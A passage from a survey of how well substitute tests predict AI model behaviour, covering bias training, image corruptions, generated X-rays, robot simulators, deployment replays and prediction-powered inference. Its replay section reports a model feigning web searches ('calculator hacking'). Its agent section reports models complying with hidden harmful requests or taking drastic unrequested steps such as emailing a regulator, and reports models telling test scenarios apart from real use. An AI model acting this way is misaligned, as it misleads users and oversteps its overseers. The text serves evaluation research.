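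They then used the reward model to train a small language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that score highly. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful, but lowered their scores on all four criteria and widened the gap between groups on DiscrimEval. This was probably because the reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers under the prompt they were written for, which rewarded the language model for tailoring its answers to race and gender.

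A training method based on the word-swapped comparison kept most of the gain in helpfulness and got the best scores from the judges. It slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. A simpler method, which penalised the model for predicting different next words under the two prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, the model trained this way recommended Black-led financial institutions and churches to a Black user, but gave a white user only general advice.

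Part of the wider gap on DiscrimEval may exist because reinforcement learning made the model's log-odds change more after any edit, not just edits to race and gender. Measuring how much the log-odds change after matched paraphrases, before and after training, would show whether this happened.

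## Whether substitute tests predict behaviour on real data

The second question that divides testers is whether the results of a substitute test match results on real data. A tester can establish that the background caused a changed answer and still not know how the model will behave in use. For example, a classifier might fail on cows pasted onto sand but recognise them on real beaches. A crude edit can also leave the cause unclear but correctly identify the models that fail on real beaches.

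Researchers usually check whether a substitute test predicts behaviour on real data by scoring several models on both and comparing the scores. Suppose three classifiers lose 2, 4 and 6 points of accuracy on generated images, and 10, 20 and 30 points on real ones. The correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, so the test would help a hospital choose the best of the three. But a hospital that expected the worst classifier to lose only 6 points on real images would be wrong by 24 points.

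### Simple corruptions and real weather

The easiest substitutes to produce are changes made by rule, such as blur or artificial fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to such changes at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. It argued that these comparisons should control for ordinary accuracy, because a more accurate classifier tends to do better on any set of images.

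Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested models that label each pixel of a street scene as, for example, road or pedestrian. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to ordinary photographs and compared each model's scores on these images with its scores on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night.

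| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Performance on artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, although the two looked quite different to a person. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog less well than artificial frost did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it can predict. These correlations are between scores rather than losses of accuracy, so part of the 0.759 probably reflects some models being better overall.

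### Generated X-rays and real scanners

Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make of scanner, Philips or IDC, and measured how their performance changed on the other make. They measured this on real X-rays from other patients, then on generated versions of the original patients' X-rays that showed how the other scanner might have recorded them. They compared the losses in performance directly, and also tested the generated counterfactuals against simple changes to the X-rays.

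Matching the two groups of patients by age and pneumonia left real test sets of 6,179 Philips images and 2,542 IDC images. Each generated test set had the same number of images and the same share of pneumonia cases as its real counterpart.

The units of comparison are 18 classifiers, one for each combination of three network designs, three random seeds and two training scanners. Each classifier contributes one data point, which pairs its change in performance on generated images with its change on real ones. Testing on thousands of X-rays makes each point more precise, but there are still only 18 points. The points also share test images and network designs, so Stammel and colleagues did not calculate p-values.

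They repeated the experiment with the patient's recorded sex, with sex and scanner together, and with mammograms. In the mammogram test, nine classifiers trained on images from one scanner graded breast density on images from three others. For comparison, they applied five simple changes to the original images: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. The table shows how well each method predicted the real changes in performance. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of results that the test puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

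| What changed | Correlation, generated | Correlation, best simple change | τ, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | Weaker | 0.53 |

The generated images were clearly better predictors. Classifiers performed worse when moved to Philips images and better when moved to IDC images, and tests on generated images correctly predicted the direction of both changes. Tests using simple changes failed to predict the improvement and underestimated the decline. However, Stammel and colleagues applied each simple change at one fixed strength, and their classifiers had trained on images with similar changes to colour and blur. Tuning the strength might give better predictions.

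The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because the 18 classifiers form two groups of nine that moved in opposite directions. Of the 153 pairs of classifiers, 81 have one member from each group. If every classifier followed its group's direction, a test that predicted only those directions would order all 81 correctly. With the other 72 pairs in random order, τ would be 81/153, or 0.53. The actual τ was 0.49. The test therefore predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but it apparently could not rank the classifiers that faced the same change. A hospital with a Philips scanner would need that ranking to choose between two classifiers.

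The results for recorded sex are better in this respect, because a τ of 0.70 is higher than the two groups alone could produce. It implies that the test correctly ordered at least two thirds of the pairs within the groups.

With mammograms, the generated tests predicted the direction of the performance change correctly in 96% of cases, but they underestimated the size of the drop, especially for a scanner called the Senograph 2000D. The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For that scanner, the predictions were off by 0.031 on average, barely better than the 0.033 for the best simple image change.

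These tests also needed real images from the target scanners. Stammel and colleagues trained their generator on images from every scanner in the experiment, though without diagnoses or images from the test patients. A hospital could use this method if it had plenty of unlabelled images from a new scanner but too few diagnosed cases to test a classifier. It could not use the method before the scanner had produced any images. The results therefore support using generated counterfactuals to reduce the need for labels and matched patients, but not to replace real data.

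### Edited scenes rebuilt in a laboratory

Robots allow a more direct check because researchers can physically rebuild an edited scene, as the makers of 3DB did with their rendered room. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers at Google DeepMind used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy or a large one to a photograph of the robot's table. A video model then generated what the cameras would show as the robot moved. A fourth kind of edit required the robot to handle an unfamiliar object, which changes the task and so does not test invariance.

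The team then set up the same scenes with real cloths, toys and objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions. The predicted rates were too low throughout, so they were more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the robot would succeed.

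Researchers have reported even closer agreement for newer simulators. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, found a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real evaluations. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such agreement depends on which policies the researchers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that reaches situations the others never did, or that exploits a flaw in the generated video.

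### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to reuse real inputs without editing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for language models. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of how often the new model will show it after release. Running the same checks on real traffic after release shows how accurate the forecast was.

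The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). A developer cannot know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, the replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

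The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently much more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, fabricated facts appeared in 322 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in about 5. Across the 20 rates published for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model gives a correlation of about 0.87, and the replay gives about 0.88. The replay did not beat that assumption in a planned statistical test, though it did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

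The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change from that model would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the way the replay was run. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspect a mismatch, since fixed, in the software that generated the replies. Tools such as a browser are a harder problem because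 they depend on things outside the conversation, which the replay has to imitate.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with public conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### Frequencies and causes

A replay estimates how often a behaviour will occur, but it does not show what causes it. The replay changes only the model and keeps the user's name, dialect and question the same. If the new model gives worse advice to women than to men, the reason could be their gender, or that the women in the sample asked harder questions.

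To test for invariance, a tester would have to change the name in each conversation and have the model answer both versions. The context would still be real, an advantage over short templates, but the tester would again face all the problems of separating the effect of the factor from other effects of the edit. The tester would also need several answers to each version, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

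The two kinds of test are therefore complementary. Edited pairs can reveal a dependence on gender even when it causes very few errors in practice, while replays can reveal common errors without showing whether gender contributes to them.

### What realistic settings for agents cost

Replaying is much harder for agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools. A coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls, and each may depend on files or services that have since changed. An unreleased model given access to the live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

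Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. They used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Few outside testers could match this result, since the method requires detailed records of how people used the agent.

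Testers without such records usually have a language model invent the whole scenario. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic these scenarios are by showing the tested model one transcript from an invented scenario and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the invented one about half the time. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time.

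They then made the scenarios more realistic by writing several versions of each step, revising them after a copy of the tested model criticised them, and keeping the most convincing one. This raised the figure to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5, and took roughly as much compute as extending a test from 30 turns to 235. Running the model inside the software people use for coding also helped, but a clear gap remained even when the invented sessions started from real users' requests.

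Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the more realistic scenarios, partly because it went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better because the new scenarios rarely included the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. Testers therefore cannot correct for a lack of realism by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

A simulation can be useful even when people can tell that it is artificial. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents at the bank Nubank with simulated customers. The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. Only 22% of them used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. Even so, the simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of an agent. A simpler simulator, made by prompting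 a language model directly, ranked the best version last.

The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only four versions. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed scores would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 26% of the time. Live trials provide better support. A model that Nubank chose with the help of the simulation increased the share of customers who resolved their problem without a human by 8.8 percentage points. But the bank ran live trials only on promising candidates, so we cannot tell how many good ones the simulation led it to reject.

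Most of the engineering work at Nubank went into connecting the simulator to the agent and keeping the imitation tools consistent with the real ones. The imitation tools returned plausible answers without running the bank's systems, so the tests could not reveal slow responses or changes that the real system failed to save.

### Correcting generated pairs with a few real ones

Even an inaccurate substitute can be useful if the tester also has a small number of real counterfactual pairs. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a classifier changes its diagnosis when a different scanner records the same tissue. Generated pairs are easy to produce, so the tester makes 10,000, and the diagnosis changes on 12% of them. For each of another 200 pieces of tissue, the tester has both a generated pair and a real one, because a technician scanned the piece twice.

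*Prediction-powered inference* uses the 200 to correct the 10,000. Let gᵢ be 1 if the decision changes on generated pair i and 0 if it does not, and let rᵢ be the same for the real pair. The estimate of the real flip rate is

generated flip rate + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − gᵢ),

where n is 200 and the sum covers those 200 cases. The second term measures how far the generated pairs are from the real ones on average. As Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, explain, the errors of the generator cancel out:

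E[g] + E[r] − E[g] = E[r].

The estimate is therefore correct on average no matter how bad the generator is, as long as the 200 cases are drawn at random from the same population as the 10,000. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

The generator's quality determines how precise the estimate is. Suppose 24 of the 200 generated pairs also flip, again 12%. The table shows two generators that differ in how often they agree with the real pairs.

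| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the generated pair flips | 11 | 3 |
| Only the real pair flips | 4 | 1 |
| Both flip | 13 | 21 |
| Corrected flip rate | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Standard error, corrected | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Standard error, real pairs alone | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

For generator A, the average difference is (4 − 11)/200 = −0.035, so the estimate is 12% − 3.5% = 8.5%. The differences have a variance of 15/200 − 0.035² = 0.0738. Adding the small sampling error of the 10,000 generated pairs gives a standard error of

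√(0.0738/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/10,000) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The 17 flips among the 200 real pairs alone also give 8.5%, with a standard error of √(0.085 × 0.915/200), or 2.0 points. The 10,000 generated pairs added almost nothing to this estimate because generator A's results differ from those of the real pairs in 15 cases, nearly as many as there are real flips.

Generator B disagrees in only 4 cases. The average difference is −0.01, the estimate is 11%, and the same calculation gives a standard error of 1.0 point, about half the error from the real pairs alone. The tester would need about 890 real pairs to get the same standard error without the generator.

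A worse generator can make the estimate less precise. With 15 disagreements in each direction, the standard error would be 2.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the real pairs alone. Generating more pairs would not help, since nearly all of the error comes from the 200 differences.

The tester can reduce this risk by giving the generated pairs less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the formula that multiplies every generated result by a number λ. The original formula has λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the generator. For generator A, the best value is about 0.5, which reduces the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.6.

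In practice, the tester has to estimate λ from the same few real pairs. Mani and colleagues show that this can make the result worse than using real data alone if the generated and real results are only weakly related. For normally distributed data, the correlation between them has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the generated data to help, which is 0.07 with 200 pairs and 0.24 with 20. Flips are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide. Using the same pairs to choose λ and calculate the standard error also tends to make the result look too precise. The tester can avoid this by choosing λ on one half of the pairs, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

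*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a test. The method reduces the number of real cases needed by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between the predictions and the real results. The correlation is 0.60 for generator A, which would save about 37% of the real pairs, and 0.90 for generator B, which would save about 82%.

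Savings in a real experiment were smaller than the rule of thumb suggests. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined 60 real trials of a robot arm with hundreds of simulated ones. When the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, they needed over 25% fewer real trials, about half the predicted saving. The saving was probably smaller because they gave the simulation full weight and used cautious confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. With a correlation of 0.59, they needed over 20% fewer. In another set of trials, the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

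Their extra simulations used objects from a different collection, filtered to resemble the real ones. Strictly, this breaks the condition that both sets come from the same population. A tester would have the same problem if they used real pairs from healthy tissue to correct generated pairs for common cancers, and they could not detect it from the standard error.

The correction also applies only to averages, such as the flip rate or average sensitivity. It does not show which of the 10,000 generated flips are real, and it cannot correct the worst case. It requires real pairs, which can be collected for the scanner that records a tissue slide but not for a patient's sex.
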